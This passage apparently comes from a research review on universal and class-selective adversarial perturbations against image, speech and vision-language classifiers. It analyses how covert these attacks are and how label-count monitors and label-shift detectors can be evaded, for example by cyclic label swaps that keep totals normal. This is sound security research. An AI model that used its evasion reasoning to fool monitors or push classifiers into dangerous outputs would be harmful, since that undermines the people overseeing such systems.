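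Their main illustrations use one randomly chosen photograph, but the 2021 experiments support the same account with the whole ImageNet validation set. The average scores of the perturbed photographs almost matched the scores of the perturbation alone, and most photographs got the label the network gave the perturbation. When Zhang and colleagues optimized for this dominance directly, by making each perturbed image resemble the perturbation as closely as possible, the fooling rate on ResNet152 fell from 90.2% to 80.2%.

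Vadillo and colleagues found the same link in speech. As they computed a perturbation, its fooling rate rose with the share of inputs classified as the dominant label (average correlation 0.87) and with the network's confidence that the perturbation itself belonged to that label (0.79).

They then tested the explanation in reverse by computing perturbations designed only to make the network confident in one chosen label. If a universal perturbation works because it contains strong features of a class, these should also fool the network. They did to a degree, with average fooling rates of 33% for "left" and 30% for "unknown", the two labels that had usually dominated before, and 17% to 26% for the others. The chosen label always received at least 83% of the misclassified recordings. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that a network is more sensitive to the features of some classes than of others,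 and that the most sensitive ones become dominant. This experiment is the most direct evidence for the feature explanation because it changes the supposed cause and measures the effect.

Another explanation is geometric. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the smallest change that pushes an image across the boundary into another class has a similar direction for many different images. A random mixture of the 100 most important directions changed nearly 38% of labels, while an equally large random perturbation changed about 10%.

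Vadillo and colleagues tested which labels such directions produce. The 50 most important directions for their speech network each changed 56.3% of the labels on average. For 42 of them, the network classified more than half of the misclassified recordings as "left" or "unknown". When they derived the directions from random noise instead, this was true of only 16. A search for a single direction that works on many inputs would therefore tend to find one that leads to these labels.

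The two explanations are compatible, since a direction in which many inputs cross into "left" could be the same thing as a pattern that the network recognises as "left". Vadillo and colleagues leave unifying the explanations to future work. Neither explains why a particular network is so sensitive to brain coral.

An attacker might try to avoid the conspicuous label. When Vadillo and colleagues barred their method from moving towards "left", "unknown" became the most common wrong label in nine of ten runs. When they barred both, the most common was "up" in most runs and "right" or "go" in the rest. The average fooling rate fell from 37.9% to 34.9% with one label barred and 33.8% with two. The attacker could therefore change the dominant label with only a small drop in the fooling rate, but barring labels one at a time never spread the errors evenly.

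Evidence is limited for newer models that combine images and text, such as CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each possible label. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) reports that its universal perturbations don't consistently steer CLIP towards one class. Many of them look like buildings to people, but CLIP often predicts concepts that seem unrelated to buildings. This fits the idea that a perturbation can contain features that affect the network's predictions but mean nothing to people.

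This finding doesn't rule out dominant labels on CLIP. The possible labels differ between datasets, so a perturbation could send most images in each dataset to one label, but a different one each time. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that the figures for ImageNet classifiers apply to vision-language models.

### Whether image-specific attacks scatter their errors

When Zhang and colleagues repeated their 2020 analysis with image-specific perturbations, the network's scores for the perturbed images correlated only weakly with its scores for the perturbations alone. The network responded to a perturbation on its own as if it were noise, and the perturbation had an effect only when added to the image it was computed for. This removes one reason to expect a dominant label, because an image-specific perturbation doesn't carry the same strong feature into every image.

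The errors of image-specific attacks can also follow a pattern. *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* compares four input-specific attacks on a speech command network, with 1,000 recordings for each of twelve labels. DeepFool moves each input towards the nearest class boundary. The fast gradient sign method makes a single step, projected gradient descent makes a series of smaller ones, and the Carlini and Wagner attack looks for a small perturbation that still produces the wrong label. The labels were equally common at the start, but all four attacks changed their distribution considerably, often in similar ways.

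A likely reason is that some labels are close to many others. Suppose an attack moves every traffic sign to its nearest wrong label, and "stop" is the nearest for three of the ten classes. "Stop" then loses all its own signs but gains those of three other classes, so its share rises from 10% to 30%. A label that isn't the nearest for any class disappears. Each label's share stays the same only if its gains equal its losses, as when two classes swap labels.

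The directions that Vadillo and colleagues studied support this explanation. These directions came from input-specific perturbations, each made for one recording, and most of the strongest still led to "left" and "unknown". Errors can therefore fall in the same classes under both kinds of attack, even though only the universal attack adds the same perturbation to every input.

*Extending Adversarial Attacks* compares attacks on one task and doesn't include a universal perturbation, so it can't show which kind of attack distorts the totals more. It does show that an untargeted attack can unintentionally leave a recognisable pattern. The paper proposes that a defender could use this pattern, and that an attacker could avoid it by choosing which wrong labels the classifier gives so that their totals look normal.

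With a tight limit on the size of the perturbation, an attacker may be unable to move a given input to most of the wrong labels. In these experiments, the fast gradient sign method reached fewer combinations of true and wrong class than projected gradient descent or the Carlini and Wagner attack, and the gaps were irregular. The settings weren't equivalent, so the results don't rank the attacks, but they show that an attacker using a limited attack may not be able to choose the error profile.

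The change in label totals also depends on how many inputs are perturbed. An attacker who perturbs 1% of them can't change any label's share by more than one percentage point, whether the perturbations are universal or image-specific. Most experiments perturb every input in the test set, although an attacker who uses image-specific perturbations may need only a few. The advantage of image-specific attacks in the label totals therefore comes partly from selecting a few inputs and partly from choosing their wrong labels, and computing a separate perturbation for each input isn't enough to gain it.

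### Similar and distant confusions

People might expect any classifier to sometimes mistake a cat for a dog. If it calls the cat brain coral, they are more likely to think something is wrong. Researchers have measured how similar the true and predicted classes are, which is useful but isn't the same as measuring people's suspicion.

Ozbulak (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, examined which classes adversarial examples ended up in. Of the examples that transferred, meaning that they also fooled a model other than the one they were made for, 71% received a label that was already among the top five predictions for the clean image. Many untargeted attacks also produced labels close in meaning to the original, according to ImageNet's class hierarchy. Ozbulak argues that evaluations should take this hierarchy into account, because changing a label from one breed of dog to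 another is a much smaller success than changing it from a dog to a lorry.

An attack that would impress researchers less may be harder to recognise, because its errors resemble the ones the classifier makes anyway.

When most images receive the same wrong label, that label can't be a natural second choice for most of them. With 1,000 labels, a label is among the top five predictions for an average of 0.5% of images. Brain coral may be somewhat more common than that, but 90.1% of photographs received it, so nearly all of those errors must be distant ones.

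Weaker universal attacks can produce a mixture of errors, some that look ordinary and some that don't. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset* (2022) maps how a universal perturbation changed labels on VOC2012, a smaller collection of photographs. A layout program given no information about the categories placed related labels, such as cat and dog, close together because the perturbation often moved images between them. A few dominant labels still stood out.

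Distance in a class hierarchy may not match how odd a mistake seems to a person, since that depends on how much the person knows. The top five predictions show which mistakes are plausible for the network, but a person may find one of them absurd.

Even when no single error looks suspicious, the number of errors may reveal an attack. Suppose a classifier normally mislabels 3 in 100 cats as dogs, and an attack raises this to 60 in 100. Anyone who knows which pictures show cats will soon notice that the classifier has become much worse at recognising them.

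Confusing similar classes can also do a lot of harm. A harmless mole may look like an early melanoma, and a left-turn sign looks like a right-turn sign. In such cases an attacker can cause an error that is both plausible and damaging.

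## Universal attacks confined to chosen classes

An ordinary universal perturbation causes errors in nearly every class. In 2020, two overlapping teams tried to let the attacker choose which classes to affect. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that an attacker could add to every image but that would cause errors only in selected classes. Benz and colleagues also wanted to control which wrong label the classifier gave, so that images of one chosen class would receive one chosen wrong label. Both teams hoped that an attack on fewer classes would raise less suspicion.

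Both papers acknowledge that these perturbations aren't strictly universal, since they aren't meant to fool the classifier on most images. They still call them universal because every image receives the same perturbation. Gupta and others had explored class-wise universal perturbations slightly earlier, in 2019, according to the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues.

### Two conflicting aims

A class-selective attack has to change the classifier's labels for most images in the chosen classes while leaving most other labels unchanged. Zhang and colleagues score an attack by how many more percentage points accuracy drops on the chosen classes than on the others.

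A perturbation computed only from images of chosen classes can also greatly reduce accuracy on other classes. Zhang and colleagues computed one from images of five classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, to attack a network called ResNet56. Accuracy fell by 63.2 percentage points to 2.0% on the five chosen classes, and by 53.7 points to 16.8% on the other 95.

They do not explain why. One possible explanation, for which there is evidence, is that networks respond to a universal perturbation as if it were an object in the picture. If so, the network would respond to it in any photograph, including those of classes the attacker never used.

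When Zhang and colleagues made sparing the other classes part of the objective, the drops were 48.8 points on the chosen classes and 17.3 on the rest. Adding this goal reduced the damage by about 14 points on the chosen classes and about 36 points on the others. In another version, the 95 spared classes dominated the objective, and the drops were only 8.0 and 1.8 points. That attack would be hard to notice, but it achieves very little.

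### What the spared classes lose

The clearest success was on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. Accuracy fell to 9.4% on the five chosen classes but was still 82.2% on the other five. The table compares this result with harder cases. Its five-class result on CIFAR-100 comes from a separate run, so it differs slightly from the one above.

| Data and network | Classes chosen | Drop on chosen classes (points) | Drop on spared classes (points) |
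|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 5 of 10 | 81.5 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | 5 of 100 | 49.0 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | 10 of 100 | 39.7 | 22.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet56 | about 20 of 100 | 34.9 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet152 | 3 aircraft classes of 1,000 | 78.7 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 3 classes of space objects of 1,000 | 20.0 | 18.5 |

On CIFAR-100, adding more classes to the attack made it weaker and less selective, and the gap shrank from about 32 points to about 13. Zhang and colleagues found, however, that the attack did best with up to ten chosen classes or with more than 90, and worse in between. With more than 90 chosen, the attack has few classes to leave unaffected, so the task is close to an ordinary universal attack.

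The attacker's choice of classes also matters. With the same network on CIFAR-10, attacking the other five classes instead raised the drop on the spared classes from 10.2 to 17.4 points. CIFAR-100 sorts its classes into groups of five related ones, and Zhang and colleagues attacked each group in turn. When they attacked large natural outdoor scenes, ResNet56 lost 67.6 points on that group and 12.1 on the other classes. When they attacked flowers, it lost 30.8 and 24.2, so the attack was barely selective. Attacking two groups at once generally worked less well than attacking one.

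The ImageNet experiments attacked five groups of three classes on each of four networks. The drop in accuracy on the chosen classes ranged from 20.0 to 78.7 points, depending on the group and the network. The drop on the other 997 classes varied much less, from 12.9 to 20.4 points, so even in the best case the attack caused additional errors on about an eighth of all images in those classes. The results for the chosen classes are less precise, because three classes have only 150 test images between them. For space objects on VGG16, the gap of 1.5 points corresponds to about two images.

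All these figures are for attackers who can compute the perturbation on the target network. Few of the practitioners whom Grosse and colleagues surveyed described systems that give outsiders this access. An attacker without it might compute the perturbation on another network and hope that it transfers. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the aircraft classes. Perturbations made for VGG16 lowered the two ResNets' accuracy by at most 2.0 points on any group of classes. Perturbations made for the ResNets transferred to VGG16 but were less selective there. The one made for ResNet152 lowered VGG16's accuracy by a reported 54.7 points on aircraft and 25.4 on everything else.

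Those two figures may be too high. The published table lists ResNet152's clean accuracy as the starting point for every network tested with this perturbation. If the drops were calculated from it, VGG16 lost about 46.7 points on aircraft and 18.7 on the rest, because its clean accuracy is lower. Either way, the damage to aircraft was only about two to two and a half times the damage to other classes, compared with almost five times on ResNet152. An attacker who has to guess at the network therefore gets a less effective attack and causes a similar or greater amount of unwanted damage.

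### Moving one class to one wrong label

Benz and colleagues call the class under attack the source class and the wrong label the attacker wants for it the sink class. Their measure, the targeted fooling ratio, is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the sink class. The attacker wants this ratio to be high for the source class and low for all other classes.

Their road-sign experiments included the error that worried them most, a right-turn sign read as a left turn. The attack made VGG16 classify 89.0% of right-turn signs as "turn left", but only 0.2% of other signs. They tried ten random pairs of classes on each of five datasets. The table gives the range of the averages across the networks tested.

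| Dataset | Source images sent to the sink class | Other images sent to the sink class |
|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs, 43 classes | 78.3–86.7% | 1.2–1.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 78.6–81.7% | 18.8–24.7% |
| Satellite images of land, 10 classes | 94.2–95.9% | 26.6–30.6% |
| Household objects, 98 classes | 99.5–99.8% | 27.5–31.9% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 73.2–77.2% | 13.7–17.6% |

Only the traffic-sign attack came close to affecting a single class. Benz and colleagues speculate that it worked so well because signs of one type all look very similar, which would make them easier to single out. If that's right, the result may not carry over to classes whose members look less alike, such as dogs or tumours.

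The seemingly moderate ImageNet figures represent many errors because there are so many other classes. If all classes are equally common, the sink class normally receives about 0.1% of labels. Under attack it receives at least 13.7% of the images from other classes, which makes it a dominant label. For every source image that reaches the sink class, roughly 190 to 230 images from other classes go there too. An attacker who wanted photographs of wigs labelled "lab coat" would therefore also cause many images of other things to receive that label.

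The targeted fooling ratio counts only changes to the target label, so it can also miss other damage. Suppose an attack turns 87 of 100 right-turn signs into "turn left" and half of all other signs into "stop". It would score 87% on the source class and a perfect 0% on the others, since none of the other signs became "turn left". Benz and colleagues' objective discourages every change to the other classes' labels, which is some reason to expect their attacks to do less hidden damage than this. But they don't report accuracy on the other classes, so the 1.2% for traffic signs may understate the damage.

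When the attack was not designed to spare other classes, it sent 74.5% of images from those classes to the sink class on ImageNet and 98.7% on CIFAR-10. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that computing a perturbation from one class doesn't limit its effect to that class.

An attacker can make the attack more selective by accepting a lower success rate. For one ImageNet pair, the attack sent 94.0% of source images and 21.4% of other images to the sink class. When Benz and colleagues doubled the weight given to sparing the other classes, these rates fell to 90.0% and 9.0%. The test had 50 source images, so the attack lost only two of them while more than halving its effect on other classes. At ten times the weight, the attack failed completely. The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-10, where doubling the weight reduced success from 84.6% to 70.8%. The method can therefore produce more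 covert results than the averages in the table, but it's unclear how far the better trade-off on one pair would hold for others.

The size of the perturbation also affects both aims. On ImageNet, success on the source class rose steeply as the norm bound increased from 2.5 to 10 brightness levels, then levelled off at around 90%, while the share of other images sent to the sink class kept rising. Beyond that point, a stronger perturbation is easier to notice in both the image and the predicted labels, but adds little to the success rate on the source class.

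With three source classes and one sink class, the attack sent on average 62.0% to 69.5% of source images and 20.8% to 28.7% of other images to the sink, depending on the network. On every network, the attack did worse on both measures than it did with one source class.

Benz and colleagues also designed a round patch that an attacker could print and place in front of a camera. Their photographs show it fooling VGG16 on an object of the source class and having no effect on another object. On ImageNet, the patch sent 80% to 96% of source images to the sink class, but also 41.6% to 44.9% of all other images. The photographs therefore show a favorable case. If the patch stayed in view of a camera that sees many kinds of object, the classifier would often give the sink label to objects outside the source class.

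### How covert the attacks really are

Benz and colleagues write that their attack raises "little suspicion", but neither group tested its attack on a human observer or a monitoring program. Their published numbers are enough to estimate roughly what someone checking the classifier's accuracy would find.

Take the result with the largest gap on ImageNet, the attack on three aircraft classes on ResNet152. If all 1,000 classes are equally common, aircraft make up 0.3% of the images, and overall accuracy falls by

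0.003 × 78.7 + 0.997 × 16.1 ≈ 0.24 + 16.05 ≈ 16.3 points,

from about 78.3% to about 62.0%. In 10,000 images, the classifier would lose about 24 correct answers on aircraft and about 1,600 on everything else. The gap of 62.6 points hides this, because it gives the average over three classes the same weight as the average over 997.

An attacker who instead computed image-specific perturbations and added them only to pictures of aircraft could at worst make the classifier misclassify all of them. It normally classifies 86.0% of these pictures correctly, so overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.003 × 86.0 ≈ 0.26 percentage points.

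Suppose an observer checks a random sample of images against the right answers and becomes suspicious when accuracy falls by more than three standard deviations of chance variation. A fall of 16.3 points reaches that level with a sample of about 60 images. A fall of 0.26 points would need about 230,000, which hardly anyone would check by hand. If the observer checks aircraft separately, though, either attack is obvious almost at once.

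The difference depends on the chosen classes being rare. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with five of the ten classes chosen, the class-selective attack lowers overall accuracy by 45.9 points. An image-specific attack that caused every image in those classes to be misclassified would lower it by 45.4 points, so when half the images are under attack, leaving the other half completely unaffected makes almost no difference to the total.

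The comparison is also a little unfair to the class-selective attack, which is only useful to an attacker who can't choose which images receive the perturbation. That attacker's realistic alternative is a perturbation that damages every class. When Zhang and colleagues aimed their method at all classes, with a tighter norm bound than in the aircraft attack, it changed 90.2% of ResNet152's labels, which is much more noticeable than a loss of 16 points.

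There is good evidence that class-selective attacks are more covert than ordinary universal ones to an observer who checks accuracy, but not that they raise little suspicion. A user who never photographs an aircraft would still see ResNet152's error rate rise from about 22% to 38%. That user might not notice, since the classifier was already wrong on about one image in five and is now wrong on about two in five. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the error rate on the spared classes rises from 7.6% to 17.8%, which is a smaller increase in percentage points but more than double the original rate.

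### Successors in 2025 and 2026

More recent work doesn't show that the damage to other classes has shrunk, mostly because it measures other things. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) describes both 2020 attacks but defines its fooling rate over images of all classes together, so a class-selective attack scores lower for every image whose classification it successfully leaves unchanged.

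The closest later work is *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, in which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) computed one perturbation for each type of colorectal tissue, alongside the universal and image-specific perturbations described earlier. Accuracy on the chosen type fell from 97.37% to 1.42% on the images used to compute the perturbation and to 29.80% on new ones. They report little effect on other tissue types but give no figure alongside that claim.

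The pathology paper should have reported how far accuracy fell on the other types, because it describes an objective that only seeks errors on the chosen type. Zhang and colleagues and Benz and colleagues both found that such an objective severely reduced accuracy on other classes. The pathology classifier may behave differently, since it is far more accurate than the CIFAR-100 network and consists of a simple classifier on top of a large network that others had already trained on tissue images. The drop described as "little" may also be large enough for a hospital to notice.

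In Wang and colleagues' scenario, the damage to other classes may not matter much. The attacker wants to harm one particular patient and knows the likely diagnosis but doesn't have the patient's images in advance. If the attacker can add the perturbation to that patient's images alone, no other patient's results change, and an operator who watches the hospital's totals would see almost no difference.

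In *Semantic Router*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for one perturbation that sends several classes of image to several different outputs, each chosen by the attacker. Benz and colleagues had tried this briefly and reported "limited success". Li and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about images in words, and they counted an attack as successful only if the answer matched the attacker's text exactly. On one of these models, Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate on ImageNet pictures was 93% with two classes and two target outputs, 66% with five of each and 31% with nine.

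An attack like this could produce a less conspicuous pattern of errors than the 2020 attacks. If each class has its own wrong output, the errors don't all fall under one label, and the attacker can choose outputs that suit the scene. In the driving examples, the targets were plausible but dangerous commands, such as "accelerate" at a red light. But the perturbations are easy to see, because they fill either a frame six pixels wide around the picture or four small squares in its corners. As targets were added, success fell faster with the squares, which cover less of the picture. With eight targets, the squares' success rate was zero on two of the three models.

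Li and colleagues' main results cover only images from the chosen classes, so they don't show what happens to images from other classes. Their analysis of the models' internal features found that the perturbation first moves all the images they tested far from where clean images lie, and the differences between classes then steer each one to its own target. If an image from another class made the same initial move, the model would probably not give its normal answer.

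In *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) seek a stealthier alternative to class-wise attacks. They study classifiers that keep adjusting to the images they receive, and object that attacking a whole class makes the target label appear conspicuously often.

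## What monitoring of predicted labels can and cannot reveal

Nguyen and Nguyen object that a class-wise attack makes one label appear conspicuously often, but they assume that somebody is counting labels. An operator can do this by recording each label's share of predictions during a period when they have no reason to suspect an attack, then comparing later shares with that baseline. The hard part is deciding how large a difference should raise an alarm, because label shares also change by chance and for ordinary reasons such as the season.

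### How many predictions an alarm takes

Suppose the ten-sign classifier normally gives each label 10% of the time. An attacker adds a universal perturbation to 20% of the images, and 82% of those come out as "stop". The share of "stop" becomes

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 82% = 24.4%.

If predictions are independent, the observed share of a label whose usual share is p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n) over n predictions. For p = 0.1 and n = 100 this is 3 percentage points, so the rise of 14.4 points is 4.8 standard errors. The exact chance of 24 or more "stop" labels on clean images is about 1 in 25,000. A normal distribution would put it at less than one in a million, but small counts don't follow that distribution closely. Even at the exact figure, an operator would be right to investigate after only 100 predictions.

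A class-selective attack that had no effect on other classes would take far longer to detect. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 equally common classes, and the attack moves 80% of one source class to one sink class. The sink label's share of predictions rises from 0.1% to 0.18%. That difference reaches three standard errors after about 14,000 predictions, when the operator would expect 14 images with the sink label and sees about 25.

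Even 14,000 predictions are too few for reliable detection, because the count varies by chance and the attack would cross the threshold only about half the time. The operator also doesn't know which label to watch, and with 1,000 labels, two or three will exceed the threshold by chance in every clean run of this length. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of labels. With this correction, the operator needs roughly 55,000 predictions to detect the attack nine times in ten while keeping the chance of any false alarm near 5% per run.

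The attacks that Benz and colleagues built are much easier to detect, because they also affect other classes. On ImageNet, even the most selective average result sent 13.7% of images from other classes to the sink label. At that rate, about four in 30 predictions would carry the label, and the chance of seeing it at least three times is about 80%. On clean images, the chance that any of the 1,000 labels appears three times in 30 predictions is about 0.4%. Because of these side effects, an operator needs only a few dozen predictions to detect the attack, rather than tens of thousands.

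### Working out what has changed

An unusual count of predicted labels shows that something has changed, but not what. One common kind of change is label shift, in which some classes become more or less common while the inputs within each class look the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. For several months it flags about 0.1% of patients, then one week in January it flags 5%. The classifier hasn't changed, so the X-rays must have, perhaps because of an outbreak.

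Their method, black-box shift estimation, works back from the labels to the true classes. If q(y) is the current share of true class y, and q(ŷ) is the current share of predicted label ŷ, then under label shift

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y),

where the sum runs over all true classes. The operator can count q(ŷ) directly. The term p(ŷ | y) is the rate at which the classifier gives label ŷ to class y, which the operator can measure on older images with known labels. That leaves one equation for each label and one unknown for each class.

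Using invented numbers for the X-ray example, suppose the classifier flags 60% of patients who have pneumonia and 0.04% of those who don't. If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, the classifier flags about 0.1% of all patients. If it now flags 5%, the true rate q satisfies 0.6q + 0.0004(1 − q) = 0.05, so about 8.3% of patients have pneumonia. The classifier misses many cases, but its errors are predictable enough for the operator to estimate how many patients have the disease.

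The method needs some images of every class in the older data, and its equations must have a single solution. There is no single solution if the classifier treats two classes exactly alike, because its label counts can't show which of the two has become more common. Lipton and colleagues prove that, when these conditions hold under label shift, the distribution of predicted labels stays the same only if the true class proportions do too. They tested this on handwritten digits by varying how many of the fives they removed. When they removed none, the test raised false alarms at the rate they had set, and when they removed half, it detected the change more often than a leading method that compared the images themselves.

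An adversarial attack breaks the main assumption, because perturbed images of a class no longer look like earlier images of that class. For the fully attacked day in the ten-sign example, with the seven other signs treated as one class, the equations imply that about 86% of the signs were stop signs, when the true figure was 10%. The test would correctly raise an alarm, but the estimate would suggest a harmless explanation, that most of the signs that day really were stop signs.

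Automatic correction could then make things worse. Lipton and colleagues propose retraining the classifier with more weight on classes that have become more common. After this attack, the retrained classifier would be even more likely to predict "stop". *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* raises a related danger for systems that update their estimates of class frequencies with every prediction. An attacker who controls the label totals could bias these systems towards chosen classes.

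Without the assumption of label shift, only half of the theorem holds. A real change in the predicted-label distribution still means that the inputs have changed, since a fixed classifier gives the same labels to the same inputs, but an unchanged distribution no longer proves that the inputs are unchanged. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) states that, without true labels for the new data, label shift can be detected only under some conditions.

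### Comparing ways to detect a shift

An operator who can see more than the final labels can use a more sensitive test. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several tests on two sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and the other of everyday objects. They changed the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating them, removing images from one class and applying an adversarial attack. They counted how often each test detected the change at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

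They used Pearson's chi-squared test for the final labels. In its simplest form, with a known baseline, the test squares the difference between each label's observed and expected counts, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. In the example where 20% of signs are attacked, 100 predictions give counts of 24.4 for "stop" and 8.4 for each of the other labels, compared with an expected 10 for each, so the total is 23.0. With ten labels, only 5% of clean runs exceed 16.9, so the test would raise an alarm.

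Rabanser and colleagues compared the old and new distributions of the scores that determine the labels. They tested each class separately, using the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, and applied the Bonferroni correction. The table shows the share of runs in which some of their tests detected a shift, averaged over all ten kinds of shift.

| What the test compares | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
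|---|---|---|---|
| Final labels | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Scores for every class | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of a second classifier, trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The test on final labels did worst with 10,000 images. A likely reason is that it discards a lot of information. If the classifier becomes less sure of a stop sign but still labels it "stop", the scores change but the label count doesn't. An operator who logs only labels is therefore using one of the weaker tests.

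For adversarial images alone, the test on scores detected the shift in 43% of runs with 100 images, 83% with 1,000 and 90% with 10,000. Each figure rests on only about 30 runs (two collections, three shares of altered images and five random splits). Rabanser and colleagues don't give a separate result for final labels under attack. Removing images from a single class was harder to detect (40% of runs with 1,000 images), even though label-shift tests are meant for this kind of change.

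The detection rate also depended on the share of images that were altered. With 1,000 images, the test on scores detected 54% of shifts when 10% of the images were altered and 84% when all of them were, averaged over all kinds of shift. Rabanser and colleagues suggest looking for individual outliers instead when only 10% of the images are unusual.

These results don't show whether universal or image-specific attacks are easier to detect, because the comparison includes only an image-specific attack, the fast gradient sign method. The attack also wasn't designed to avoid the tests. Rabanser and colleagues point out that it is trivial to construct cases where the inputs change but the tested quantities don't, and they explicitly don't offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

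### Attacks that leave the totals alone

An attack could arrange the ten signs in a circle and make the classifier mistake every sign for the next one. Right turns are then classified as left turns, left turns as stop signs, and so on until the tenth sign is classified as a right turn. If the signs are equally common, each label loses all its own images and gains the same number from the previous sign, so every label keeps its 10% share of predictions while accuracy falls to zero.

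An operator who counts only predicted labels can't detect the attack, however many predictions they collect, because the attack leaves each label's share of the predictions unchanged. This doesn't contradict Lipton and colleagues' theorem. The true classes have also kept their shares, but the attack changes the inputs the classifier receives from each class, and the theorem assumes that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same.

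An attacker can hide fewer errors when one class is very common. In a clinic where 65% of photographs show common moles and 35% show other conditions, every mole that loses its label needs a replacement from the other 35% to keep the mole total at 65%. At most 35% of photographs can therefore leave the mole category, so at least 30% keep the right label. Hiding errors in a rare class also creates other errors that people may notice. If the attacker wants 50 melanomas labelled as moles, 50 other photographs must be labelled as melanoma, and each of those patients may return to the clinic worried.

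The 2020 version of *Extending Adversarial Attacks* measured how closely its input-specific attacks could match chosen label shares on the twelve-label speech classifier. With fairly large perturbations, the three more successful variants produced label shares within about 3 percentage points of the intended ones on average, and the largest gap was under 9 points. Two of these variants fooled the classifier on almost as many recordings as was possible within the same perturbation limit, for example 87.2% against a maximum of 87.5%. The variant that came closest to the intended shares fooled it on about eight percentage points fewer. The 2023 journal version adds a classifier of emotions in tweets, and its abstract reports that the attacks could also evade label-shift detectors.

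The more closely such an attack matches the baseline, the longer it stays hidden. If a label that normally gets a twelfth of the predictions gains 3 percentage points, the increase would reach three standard errors after about 760 predictions. The average gaps in the 2020 version are taken over many intended distributions, though, and the normal distribution may be easier to match than most. An operator can detect smaller gaps by counting for longer, but only if the normal shares stay steady for that long.

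Testing a monitor against an attacker who ignores it gives little evidence of how well it works against one who doesn't. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) sets a general requirement that researchers test detectors of adversarial inputs against both a standard attack and one that takes the detector into account.

Individual adversarial inputs are no harder to detect when the total for each predicted label looks normal. Each recording still contains a perturbation that a program might find, and a listener who knows the right word can tell that the label is wrong.

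The 2020 version of *Extending Adversarial Attacks* leaves to future research the question of whether a single universal perturbation could control the label totals in the same way. That would be difficult if the perturbation pushes most inputs towards one label. When Vadillo and colleagues prevented their universal perturbations from moving towards the usual dominant labels, another label became dominant. So far, the evidence that attackers can evade monitoring of label counts comes from attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each input.

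### Label counts as a measure of stealth

Nguyen and Nguyen use label shares to measure how conspicuous an attack is. Because the classifiers they study adjust to each batch of images, an attacker who submits some of a batch's images can change the labels that other people's images receive. Their attack is designed to change the labels of only those images that carry a particular mark, which they put on 5% of the images in their tests.

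On a ten-class dataset, the divergence between the shares of predicted labels with and without an attack was over 0.03 for an earlier class-wise attack and 0.006 for a later, more selective one. If these figures use natural logarithms, an operator who knew the attack-free shares exactly and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 1,300 predictions for an 80% chance of detecting a divergence of 0.006, and about 260 for a divergence of 0.03. The selective attack is harder to notice, but an operator with a steady baseline could still detect it fairly quickly. In practice the baseline isn't steady, because the classifier keeps changing as it adapts.

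Two other measures also don't require true labels: how much the distribution of the classifier's uncertainty changes, and how consistently it labels slightly altered copies of the same image. In one experiment, a version of the attack designed only to succeed did about as well on both measures as the version also designed to be stealthy, but it produced clear spikes in the shares of predicted labels. An operator who relied on these two measures could have missed that difference, which a count of predicted labels showed.

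Nguyen and Nguyen report distances between distributions, not how often a monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate would raise an alarm. A distance of 0.006 might stand out in a factory that photographs the same ten parts every day, but fall within the normal variation on a photo-sharing site.

### Alarms without an attacker

Suppose the clinic in Lipton and colleagues' example takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week. Its classifier normally flags one and now flags 50. That increase would trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold, but there may be no attack and the classifier may be working well. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* lists label shift among the possible explanations for confident but wrong predictions, so even a run of such errors isn't necessarily caused by an attack.

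Some alarms come from changes too small to matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a significant difference between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers usually treat as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. In another experiment, they used photographs of objects taken from one range of angles as the baseline and photographs taken from the opposite range as the new data. Their tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate as before.

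Natural variation also undermines the sample-size calculations above, which assume that predictions are independent. A camera on a car may photograph the same sign in 20 consecutive frames. If all 20 get the same label, 100 predictions provide only as much evidence as five independent ones. The standard error for "stop" is then about 13 points instead of 3, and the rise to 24.4% is only 1.1 standard errors. Rabanser and colleagues leave correlated streams like this to future work.

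Counting more predictions reduces chance variation but not real changes in how common the classes are. In the example with 1,000 classes, the attack raises one label from 0.1% to 0.18% of predictions. If that label's share normally ranges from 0.05% to 0.2% over the year, an operator who compares it only with this range will have no reason to suspect an attack, even after a million predictions.

The operator can use a more specific baseline, such as the same week last year or other cars on the same road. A clinic can check whether nearby hospitals are also seeing more pneumonia. An operator could also update the baseline continuously, but an attacker could then increase the number of perturbed inputs gradually, so that each week's errors become part of the next week's baseline. Lipton and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for changes not caused by an attacker, where a longer window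 gives a more precise but less current estimate.

### Checking random cases against the truth

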